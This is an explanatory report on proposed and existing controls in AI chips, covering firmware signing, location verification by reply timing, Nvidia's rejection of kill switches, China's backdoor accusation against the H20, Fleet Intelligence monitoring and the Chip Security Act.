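# Security risks of hard-coded access points and remote-disable features in AI chips

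## What are hard-coded access points and remote-disable features?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. The best known are the data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images. Training a leading AI model often takes thousands of these chips in one data center. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Some lawmakers and researchers now also want to build controls into the chips, so that a chip reports its location or stops working when an outside party withholds permission.

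A *remote-disable feature* lets someone other than the chip's user stop or slow the chip from a distance. A *hard-coded access point* is a key, command or interface fixed in the chip's circuits or read-only memory, which the owner cannot remove or change. A remote-disable feature may depend on a hard-coded key, but it may also be software that the owner can delete. Critics, including Nvidia, say any such feature is a permanent weakness that attackers would eventually use.

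### The layers of a chip

How permanent a feature is depends on where it sits in the chip. The lowest level is the circuits, the transistors and wires that the factory etches into silicon and nobody can rearrange afterwards. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of twenty ways to regulate AI through hardware. The next level up is the boot ROM, the first code the chip runs when it powers on. The factory writes this code as part of the circuit pattern, so although it is software, it is as permanent as the circuits.

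One-time fuses are microscopic links that a current can permanently burn through, and each records a single bit. The manufacturer can burn a different pattern into every chip, so fuses are well suited to storing chip-specific data, such as a serial number or a secret key. Ansari reports that the keys the H100's security system depends on are fused onto the chip at the factory. Some proposed designs would also burn fuses as a last resort, to permanently disable the chip if somebody tries to open its casing.

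The layers above the fuses can be changed. Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip's own controllers, and the manufacturer can usually replace it with an update. The driver runs on the host computer and passes work from the operating system to the chip. Management software is the layer above the driver, and it lets a data-center operator monitor temperatures, errors and usage across a fleet of chips. The operator can normally decide whether to install it.

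A control near the bottom of the stack is hard for the owner to remove, which suits a regulator worried about smugglers, but it is also hard for the manufacturer to repair, which worries security engineers. Firmware offers a compromise because the manufacturer can fix it but the owner cannot alter it, as long as the check that guards updates works. The layers also depend on one another. For example, the H100's circuits already count arithmetic operations, but Ansari thinks the counters would be weak evidence against a determined cheat because firmware interfaces expose them and their designers meant them for debugging.

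### How a chip recognizes an order

A chip cannot directly identify who sent it a file, so it relies on digital signatures. The manufacturer generates two matching numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can share with anyone. It can use the private key to compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but there is no known practical way to forge one.

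The H100 and other chips with secure boot check the manufacturer's signature on firmware before running it. Before production, the manufacturer stores its public key, or a short digest of it, in the chip's boot ROM or fuses. When it finishes a new firmware version, perhaps years later, it runs the file through a hash function to produce a short fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with its private key. The file and signature can then be sent by any route, even through an untrustworthy website. When the chip starts up, its boot code recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature against the stored public key. If even one bit of the file has changed, the check fails and the firmware does not run.

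In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the private key is a number *d* and the public key is *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve and *dG* means *G* added to itself *d* times. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but recovering *d* from *Q* is infeasible. To sign a fingerprint *h*, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k*, takes *r* as the x-coordinate of *kG*, and computes *s* = (*h* + *rd*)/*k*, working modulo the order of *G*. The chip, which has *Q* but not *d*, checks the signature by computing (*h*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*. Since *Q* is *dG*, this sum equals ((*h* + *rd*)/*s*)*G*, which for a valid signature is *kG*, so its x-coordinate must be *r*. The check needs very little silicon. Ansari describes an off-switch design by a researcher named Petrie that uses about 40,000 transistors for each block that performs the check, or one two-millionth of the transistors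 in an H100.

A valid signature proves only that whoever made it had the private key, usually called the signing key. The chip cannot check whether that person was authorized to use the key, so if a thief copies it, the chip will accept the thief's signatures as it would the manufacturer's.

Chips can also produce signatures themselves, as in attestation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) defines attestation as a process in which a chip proves its identity with a unique cryptographic key inside the device, and an outside server checks the proof. This puts the secret key in the customer's building, within reach of someone who may want to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as the main security problem, because anyone who extracts a chip's private key can make another device impersonate it.

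### Four questions for telling them apart

A *backdoor* is a deliberately added way into a system that bypasses its normal access checks. An ordinary *vulnerability* is a design or coding mistake that lets an attacker do something the designers meant to prevent, and the victim may never learn which of the two an intruder used.

Remote-disable features come in two forms. A *deadman's switch* stops the chip unless the chip keeps receiving permission, while an *off command* leaves it running until a signed order to stop arrives. Permission is usually a *license*, a signed message that lets the chip run for a limited amount of work or time. The *authorizer* is the party that holds the private key and decides whether to issue a license.

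*Location verification* checks that a chip is where its seller says it is. The usual method times the chip's signed reply to a "landmark" server at a known place, as the AI publication Transformer explains in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. If a buyer in Kuala Lumpur had secretly sent the chip on to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, a server in Singapore could not receive its reply in under 17 milliseconds. Network congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

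In public debate, people often use "backdoor" and "kill switch" for all of these features, but the features differ in four ways. A feature may be secret, or it may be disclosed, so that buyers and outside experts know that it exists and how it works. Its keys stay secret either way. It may be fixed, or an update may be able to change it. The user may control it, or someone else may. Finally, it may read data, report facts or stop the chip, and this determines the direct harm from misuse. A hijacked location check exposes where a chip is, while a hijacked off command can halt a hospital's computers.

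| Example | Secret or disclosed? | Fixed or updatable? | Who controls it? | What does it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret maintenance key | Secret | Fixed, if it sits in circuits or ROM | The manufacturer, and anyone who learns the key | Potentially all three |
| Phone's remote wipe | Disclosed | Updatable | The phone's owner | Stops: it erases the phone |
| Location check | Disclosed | Usually updatable | The user if it is optional, a manufacturer or regulator if it is compulsory | Reports a fact |
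| License requirement | Disclosed | Fixed in the strictest designs | The authorizer | Stops or slows the chip |
| Coding error | Unknown until someone finds it | Updatable in firmware, fixed in the boot ROM | Whoever finds it | Depends on the error |

Only the maintenance key is clearly a backdoor. A license requirement that the manufacturer discloses is one of the chip's normal access checks, even if the owner dislikes it, but the same circuit would be a backdoor if the manufacturer hid it.

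The location check is the hardest feature to classify, because it can turn from a reporting feature into a dead man's switch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a separate security processor alongside the AI chip, considers devices that enter a restricted mode when they cannot confirm an allowed location. Whoever runs the landmark servers could then shut down a particular chip by not answering its requests. As partial remedies, the paper suggests making the requests anonymous, so that the servers' operator could not tell which to ignore, or having the chip accept landmarks from several rival states.

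A vendor can also make an optional monitoring tool mandatory, with or without changing its code. In December 2025, Nvidia presented its fleet-monitoring software as an optional service that customers install themselves. TechSpot reported that the software could show where a chip was operating but could not disable it. On November 30, 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, now named Fleet Intelligence, to verify their chips' location and identity.

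### Why anyone proposes them

Smuggling is the most immediate reason. In a typical scheme, the researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer, a shell company legally imports chips into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would address smuggling through location verification. Its co-sponsor Bill Foster wants to add a license requirement through a separate bill next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que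 sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

Other proponents worry less about stolen chips than about what people might do with large numbers of chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas a government can detect large clusters of chips, deny people access to them and measure what they can do. Only a few companies also control key steps in making the chips. The tools they examined included remote enforcement through hardware and a rule that several parties must approve a risky training run. They listed the concentration of power among the dangers and said they disagreed about which tools would be desirable.

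The remaining motive is to verify international agreements. If two governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying but would not want inspectors reading its own models. Chips that produce signed records of their computations might supply that proof. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and suggests that states that make advanced chips could require a co-processor that needs an ongoing signed certificate from another party.

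Finding smuggled chips requires information about their location, while stopping a forbidden training run remotely requires a way to halt the hardware. Ansari considers software-based location checks achievable in the near term but says hardware off-switches still need research and development.

### Nvidia's argument and the reply to it

In August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, the company published its case against such controls, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. One of its headings is "Hard-Coded, Single-Point Controls Are Always a Bad Idea". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer.

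Reber argued that a switch built into the hardware is a flaw that users cannot remove and that hostile actors could find and use. He said sound security depends on "defense in depth", meaning layered safeguards that prevent one failure from bringing down the whole system, and that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies rushed to remove the danger. He wrote that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities and not to create them. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, as a precedent. He considered the stakes high because Nvidia's processors also run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars.

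Reber likened a chip with a remote-disable feature to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He rejected the comparison with a phone's remote wipe, which is optional software that the user controls.

Some of Nvidia's arguments apply to the current proposals better than others. The warnings about secret backdoors do not apply to a feature that the law requires and the manufacturer documents. The comparison with Spectre assumes that a deliberate control with a guarded key is as dangerous as an accidental flaw, which is part of what Nvidia needs to show. The objections that the feature would be permanent and would create a single point of failure are much harder to dismiss, because disclosing the feature would solve neither problem.

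Proponents counter that engineers can make a control safe if it is disclosed and narrow. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that security specialists think location verification is possible without compromising a chip's integrity or its users' confidentiality. That claim does not extend to features that can disable a chip. As safeguards for licenses, proponents suggest open-source designs that outsiders can inspect and rules that require approval from a majority of governments.

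Even sympathetic researchers doubt that today's hardware is secure enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the record of hardware security features "mixed at best", says that most high-performance chips appear not to have been tested by leading outside attackers, and warns that a flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Ansari would accept less than perfect protection as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does under nuclear inspections. That may be enough against a cheating owner who fears discovery, but it offers less against a saboteur who has stolen the authorizer's key, because the chips will have stopped before anyone finds the evidence.

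## Do AI chips sold today contain either one?

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI chip now on sale contains a hidden backdoor or a remote-disable feature. The H100 and other secure-boot chips do contain a hard-coded access point, because they check their firmware with a public key that the owner cannot change. Manufacturers disclose this arrangement. It protects owners from forged firmware, but it also lets a manufacturer change what a chip does long after selling it.

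### China's accusation against the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, making it weak enough to comply with US export limits. The US government banned it anyway in April 2025 and allowed it again a few months later, according to cash.ch's *China befragt Nvidia zu Sicherheit bei KI-Chips*. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia over the chip. Yicai Global's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that the CAC wanted Nvidia to explain the security risks and provide supporting documents.

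Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translated the CAC's reasons for the summons. The CAC wrote that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for locating chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. Lawmakers had proposed tracking functions in the Chip Security Act, but a proposal for future chips does not show that the H20 has them. The CAC did not name the experts or describe any test of a chip. As cash.ch noted, it relied on reports from the United States and cited no technical findings of its own.

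Reports word the second claim differently. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quoted a news report in which the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" and a remote shutdown. In Geopolitechs' translation, the experts said only that the technology was mature, and cash.ch's German wording means "ready for the market". The difference matters because a company can have a technology ready without having built it into a particular chip.

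Nvidia replied the same evening. According to Geopolitechs, a spokesperson told the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Reber's post followed in August. In December 2025 Nvidia told Reuters more specifically that its GPUs had no feature that would let Nvidia or any remote actor disable them. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reproduced the statement.

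The Chinese state newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", and Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with links to the state, called the H20 unsafe and implied that it had hardware backdoors, according to Notebookcheck. Futu News published a translated article on how such a backdoor might work. The chip's power management could cut the supply after a preset condition was met, such as 500 hours of use, or altered startup firmware could check the chip's location or authorization. The translated passages include no claim that anyone had found either mechanism in an H20.

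Beijing has acted in line with its suspicions. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices over several weeks discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work. In January 2026, China also restricted imports of the more powerful H200. Analysts quoted in BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) suggested several motives, including security, trade bargaining and help for domestic chipmakers. World Journal's *紐時：中國多家空殼公司 向Nvidia買H200晶片* (November 2026) attributed Beijing's caution over Nvidia chips to its support for Chinese ones. Beijing might have discouraged purchases for these reasons whether or not its engineers had found anything, so the restrictions are weak evidence of a backdoor.

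As of December 2026, neither the CAC nor an independent laboratory appears to have published a technical finding about the H20.

### What could settle the question

The accusation would be much easier to prove than to disprove. An outside laboratory could prove it by observing a hidden trigger stop a single H20, provided that other laboratories could repeat the test. Clearing the chip would require ruling out every possible trigger.

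A commenter on Schneier's post suggested grinding and etching a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and comparing them with chips known to be good. This could expose a circuit that somebody had added to a few shipments, but comparing H20s with one another would not reveal a circuit that Nvidia had built into all of them. To find that, inspectors would need Nvidia's design files as a reference and would have to work out what circuits containing billions of transistors do. They would also need the firmware's source code and a way to confirm that the code on the chip came from it, and they would have to check the firmware again after every update.

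Nvidia's denial does not prove that its chips contain neither feature, because the company would have the same commercial reasons to issue a false denial. Even if Nvidia is being honest, a supplier or rogue employee could have added either feature without management knowing.

The lack of a published finding is somewhat better evidence. China has capable chip engineers, access to the hardware and a strong motive to embarrass an American supplier, and more than sixteen months have passed since the summons. This makes a crude backdoor less likely, but a well-hidden one could still have gone undetected, since a dormant circuit behaves normally until it is triggered. A government that found a backdoor might also keep quiet in order to use it, or to hide what its engineers can detect.

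Other readers of Schneier's blog doubted that a remote shutdown could work at all, because a GPU does not handle its computer's network connection and a military data center may have no outside connection. This is a good objection to an off command, but it does not apply to a timer like the one in the article about 500 hours of use, because a timer needs no message from outside.

### What a vendor's signature already allows

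A vendor can restrict a chip it has already sold without using a backdoor. It can write and sign new firmware or a new driver that slows certain kinds of work, stops working after a given date or requires a license. The chip's security checks will accept the update because it is genuine. Nvidia's statement that no feature lets it disable a GPU can be true of today's software, but it does not rule out adding such a feature later.

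The customer's main protection is that somebody has to install the update. A data-center operator can test a new version on a few machines and keep the old one if the new one behaves differently. An isolated site may hardly ever update. But an operator who stays on old software misses security fixes, and newer programs may eventually require a newer driver. Updates therefore give the vendor slower and more visible control than an off command would, though customers cannot easily escape that control for the life of the chip. Anyone who steals the signing key gains part of the same control, and hackers stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates in 2022.

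Nvidia openly restricted its own products in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards. That February it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculations for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the card's mining speed by about half. Games still ran at full speed. Nvidia said the driver, firmware and chip verified one another through a "secure handshake" that would stop anyone from removing the limiter. The company announced the restriction before the cards went on sale and said it would not slow cards that people already owned.

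Nvidia itself caused the limiter's first failure. In March 2021 it released a test driver for developers that mistakenly included internal code, which switched the limiter off on some RTX 3060 systems. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies with a valid Nvidia signature were already circulating. The company later added limiters to other models. Meanwhile, mining software programmers found ways around the detection, at first recovering only part of the lost speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed on most of the limited cards.

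For AI chips, the episode mainly shows how owners can defeat a restriction. Miners had physical possession of the cards and earned money from every extra calculation, much as a smuggler's customer would profit from unlocking an AI chip. Nvidia's limiter was also harder to get right than a license check would be, because it had to recognize one kind of calculation among many, while a license check would only have to verify a signature. The mistaken driver is a more general warning. Nvidia signed the wrong file without any attacker breaking the cryptography, and an authorizer could make the same mistake.

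### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

The closest thing to a tracking feature on Nvidia's current chips is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia, the data cover power use, temperature, workload, memory errors, the links between chips, and driver and firmware versions. Customers can view the data on a dashboard and set alerts. The service is free, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

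The service can also use attestation to check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. A server at Nvidia compares the chip's signed measurements of its firmware and settings with reference values that the company recorded when it built the firmware. This works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but cannot confirm their identity this way.

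Nvidia has published much less about how it determines location. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", meaning servers that the customer enrolled at the same site, so the location may partly be what the customer entered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that the software estimates location from data about the chips and from network delays. Reuters described the result as an estimate of the country, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs made the much stronger claim that the software can pinpoint each GPU. A country-level estimate would be enough to expose a chip that had moved from Malaysia to China, but not one that had moved to another building in the same city.

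According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence cannot disable anything. The company said in 2025 that the software could not change a GPU's configuration or operation, and in 2026 it described the agent as read-only. Outside programmers can check this claim against the agent's published code, but the code does not show what Nvidia's cloud service does with the data or what a future firmware update might contain.

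The service was at first entirely voluntary, which Jacobs thought made it nearly useless against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. Nvidia then required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips, as Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the service for all non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence already monitored more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. A month earlier, a spokesperson had said there were tens of millions of Nvidia GPUs in approved countries. If that figure counts comparable chips, the service covered well under 1 percent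 of them.

The purpose is to let providers show American export officials which chips they have and where. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* noted that the company has not announced penalties for providers that fail to comply. Nvidia has also not given a start date or a method for checking location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

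This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's position in August 2025. Reber's post presented optional, user-controlled software as the responsible alternative to hardware controls, and Nvidia promised monitoring "with the user's knowledge and consent". A neocloud in Malaysia will still know about the agent, but it will have to consent in order to do business. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips.

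The requirement means Nvidia can no longer claim that its monitoring is always the customer's choice, but it does not contradict the company's denial of "kill switches". Fleet Intelligence is still disclosed software that Nvidia can repair and an operator can physically remove. An operator who removes it risks losing future supplies, but the chips already installed keep running.

A dishonest buyer can still evade the requirement. A shell company that intends to resell its chips has no reason to enroll them, and if a provider's chips stop reporting, Nvidia cannot tell whether they are broken, disconnected or in another country. That is presumably why Nvidia also wants site visits.

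### What exposed monitoring data gave away

Another Nvidia monitoring tool, DCGM Exporter, has already exposed data from customers' hardware to strangers. It runs on a GPU server and publishes readings from the chips for the operator's other software to collect. Operators are supposed to keep it on an internal network. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reported that the Israeli security firm Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers where anyone could read the data without a password. The servers held more than 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, and belonged to nearly 300 organizations.

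In October 2026 Lava reported that 32 of the chips it had found this way were B300s at internet addresses that appeared to be Chinese. Exporting B300s to China requires an American license. The Information, a technology publication, linked the addresses to the state-owned carrier China Telecom. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava warned that a proxy or private network could make a server elsewhere look Chinese, and that the finding did not prove any export violation. Carriers also assign addresses to their customers, so the addresses do not show that China Telecom owned the chips. The Tom's Hardware headline *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* still treats both the location and the crime as established.

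Nvidia did not dispute the finding. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products and called smuggling "a nonfactor". Five weeks later the company made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds in order to combat smuggling.

The exposed data would interest people other than export investigators. Each server revealed the exact model of its GPUs, a unique identifier for each one, and how heavily they were being used. A competitor could use this to estimate a company's capacity, and a thief could identify buildings worth robbing if the servers' network addresses could be traced to them. Lava also examined Node Exporter, a general monitoring tool from another developer, and found 12,096 public servers that revealed details of their Nvidia networking equipment. One exposed its server model, operating system and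 firmware versions, which would help an intruder choose known flaws to try.

DCGM Exporter itself also had a flaw. About a quarter of the exposed servers left debugging pages open to anyone, and an attacker could crash the exporter by sending these pages enough requests to exhaust its memory. The operator would then be unable to monitor the GPUs' condition, and the strain could slow AI work on the same machine. Lava's researchers first blamed careless operators, but they then reproduced the problem with Nvidia's unmodified official software. Nvidia rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity, published a bulletin in July 2026 and fixed it in a new version. Nobody has reported an attack that used it.

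Fleet Intelligence's agents send their data to Nvidia, so customers do not have to publish anything on the open internet. This avoids the mistake Lava found, but it also puts many companies' inventories in one place, where a single break-in could expose them all. Nvidia can limit the damage by collecting less data and deleting it sooner. It still needs the chips' locations and identities, which are the reason for the requirement and also what a spy would most want to steal.

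## Would the Chip Security Act require a kill switch?

Congress has considered two main versions of the Chip Security Act, and neither requires chipmakers to build in a remote-disable feature. But the Senate bill of May 2025 would let the Commerce Department require one later. A House rewrite drops the phrase that suggested such a requirement and adds a reassurance about kill switches, but it does not ban them. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, though they had not yet published the final text.

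### Two versions of the act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) has one immediate technical requirement, location verification. Within 180 days of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require it on advanced AI chips, and on computers that contain them, before anyone exports them or transfers them abroad. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so a chipmaker would not necessarily have to add new circuits. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill, S. 1705, on May 8, 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced its House companion, H.R. 3447, a week later.

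Companies with export licenses would also have to report to Commerce if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. Commerce could keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user.

Section 4(b) of the bill would give Commerce, working with the Defense Department, a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to check what work a chip is doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The study would have to cover each mechanism's cost, how easily someone could defeat it, and whether it might introduce new vulnerabilities. If the Commerce Secretary then judged a mechanism appropriate, the Secretary would have to require it on exported chips within two more years.

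On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text for H.R. 3447 by 42 votes to 0, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (*Chip Security Act*). The substitute gives Commerce a year instead of 180 days and calls for reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce can choose among several acceptable methods, including on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the text specifies "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, so a dishonest owner could prepare.

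Huizenga offered similar text on June 28, 2026, as an amendment to the House defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) accepts audits, regular attestations from a trusted company that controls the chips, timing checks through a landmark server, or anything else Commerce finds convincing. Commerce could set different rules for different regions and companies.

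| | Senate bill as introduced, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A check for illegal diversion within one year |
| Reports to Commerce | License holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check cannot rule out diversion |
| Later study | Names methods to modify how illegally acquired chips function | Drops those methods but keeps "any other method" against unauthorized use |
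| After the study | Commerce must require whatever it finds appropriate | Commerce may require it |
| Remote-disable features | No clause about them | A clause says the act does not direct Commerce to require them |

### The dispute over section 4(b)

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the act, argues that because the study in section 4(b) of the Senate bill must examine ways to modify a chip's functionality, manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch. It considers such a requirement quite possible because two research organizations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, proposed on-chip controls in January 2024. RAND's ideas included a license requirement. The cybersecurity center fears that attackers could use such a mechanism against hospitals and critical infrastructure, since manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and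 allied countries.

Cotton's text could lead to a kill switch requirement. "Modify the functionality" is broad enough to cover slowing or stopping a chip, and the Secretary would have to require a mechanism after finding it appropriate. The limit to illegally acquired chips would not reassure legitimate owners much, because nobody knows at export which chips smugglers will divert, so the manufacturer would have to put the mechanism in all of them.

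But the Center's phrase "in effect" leaves out two decisions. The study would have to identify a workable mechanism, and the Secretary would have to approve it after considering the new vulnerabilities it might create. Under the bill's deadlines, the requirement might not take effect until three years after enactment. The Center says the original House bill calls for the same kind of study, by Commerce alone, so the Center's criticism applies to both bills as introduced.

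Supporters of the act read it differently. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page answering critics, claims that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. It quotes a clause about mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofencing mechanism would restrict a chip's operation outside a permitted area.

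That clause is not in Cotton's bill, but the same words are in Huizenga's amendment. The Action Fund also quotes the House committee's wording on audits, so it was evidently reading a House rewrite, and the two organizations are partly arguing about different texts.

Even the House wording does not forbid a remote-disable feature. The clause begins, "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", and then lists actions that the act does not order but also does not prohibit. A ban would say that the Secretary may not require such a mechanism.

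The rest of the amendment gives the Secretary of Commerce some discretion. Commerce would have to review possible improvements to the checks within two years, and then every year for three more years. The review would cover "any other method" the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. Commerce could then require the improvements it identified. Another clause preserves the department's existing export-control powers, so Commerce could conceivably try to make a remote-disable feature a condition of an export license.

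A chipmaker that challenged such an order would have good arguments. The improvements are supposed to build on mechanisms that check for diversion, and stopping a chip does not reveal where it is. Under the amendment, Commerce must also prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks. A judge might well read the kill-switch clause as evidence that Congress did not want kill switches, even though the clause does not ban them.

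A remote-disable requirement is therefore a real possibility under Cotton's text, but unlikely and open to legal challenge under the House text. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to propose a license requirement in a separate bill next year, which also suggests that he does not think this act provides one.

The House clause likewise says the act does not direct Commerce to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. A manufacturer could comply through a software update that uses the attestation key already in the chip. This would not add a new hard-coded access point, but the check would be only as trustworthy as the existing key.

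### How reply timing locates a chip

The Action Fund's main example of a harmless way to comply is verifying a chip's location by timing its reply. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance or reuse an old one.

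The server then converts the time into a maximum distance. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second, or two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the whole exchange takes time *t*, and the chip needs at least time *p* to produce its signature, the signals were traveling for at most *t* − *p*. They had to go there and back, so the distance *d* along the fiber satisfies

*d* ≤ 200,000 km/s × (*t* − *p*) / 2.

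If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds and *p* is set to zero to be safe, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers of fiber away from the server. If the server's operator knows that every chip of this model takes at least 2 milliseconds to sign a reply, the limit falls to 800 kilometers. Cables seldom run straight, so the straight-line distance to the chip is usually shorter than the limit.

The calculation assumes that the signal traveled only through ordinary fiber. Radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, so someone cheating with a chain of radio links could answer in 10 milliseconds from nearly 1,500 kilometers away. A regulator that expects determined cheating should use the larger figure. The regulator can narrow the area by adding servers elsewhere, because the chip must be within range of every server that receives a fast reply.

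The Action Fund says the method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 kilometers). Light in fiber makes a round trip over that distance in only 0.8 milliseconds, so the server would have to be near the chip and its operator would have to know the signing time very precisely. A few dozen servers around the world could not be that close to every data center. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law calls timing methods complex and often unreliable for finding a precise location. That is a fair objection to the 50-mile figure, but it matters less for detecting smuggling, which usually requires distinguishing one country from another.

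An honest owner may fail a check because a congested connection delays the reply, but the server can repeat the challenge many times and keep the fastest reply. A smuggler can also add delay on purpose, which makes the result less informative.

Whether a smuggler benefits from deliberately delaying a chip's replies depends on when the law requires a company to report. A reply that takes 200 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one on a bad connection in Kuala Lumpur. Under Cotton's bill, a company has to report only if it has credible information that something is wrong, and a slow reply alone might not qualify. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a check failed to rule out diversion, after a reasonable time for repairs. The smuggler would then gain little by slowing the replies.

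A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to receive the challenge, forward it to the chip in China and send the signature back. The internet address would look Malaysian, but the relay could not make the chip appear closer to the server, because the measured response time would include the trip to China and back. This is the method's main advantage over checking internet addresses, which a proxy can disguise.

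The timing shows how far away the chip's private key is, which may not be where the chip is. If someone has copied the key, a device near the server can sign the challenges on time while the chip works in China. Whoever copied the key could impersonate only that chip, whereas an authorizer's stolen key could affect many chips.

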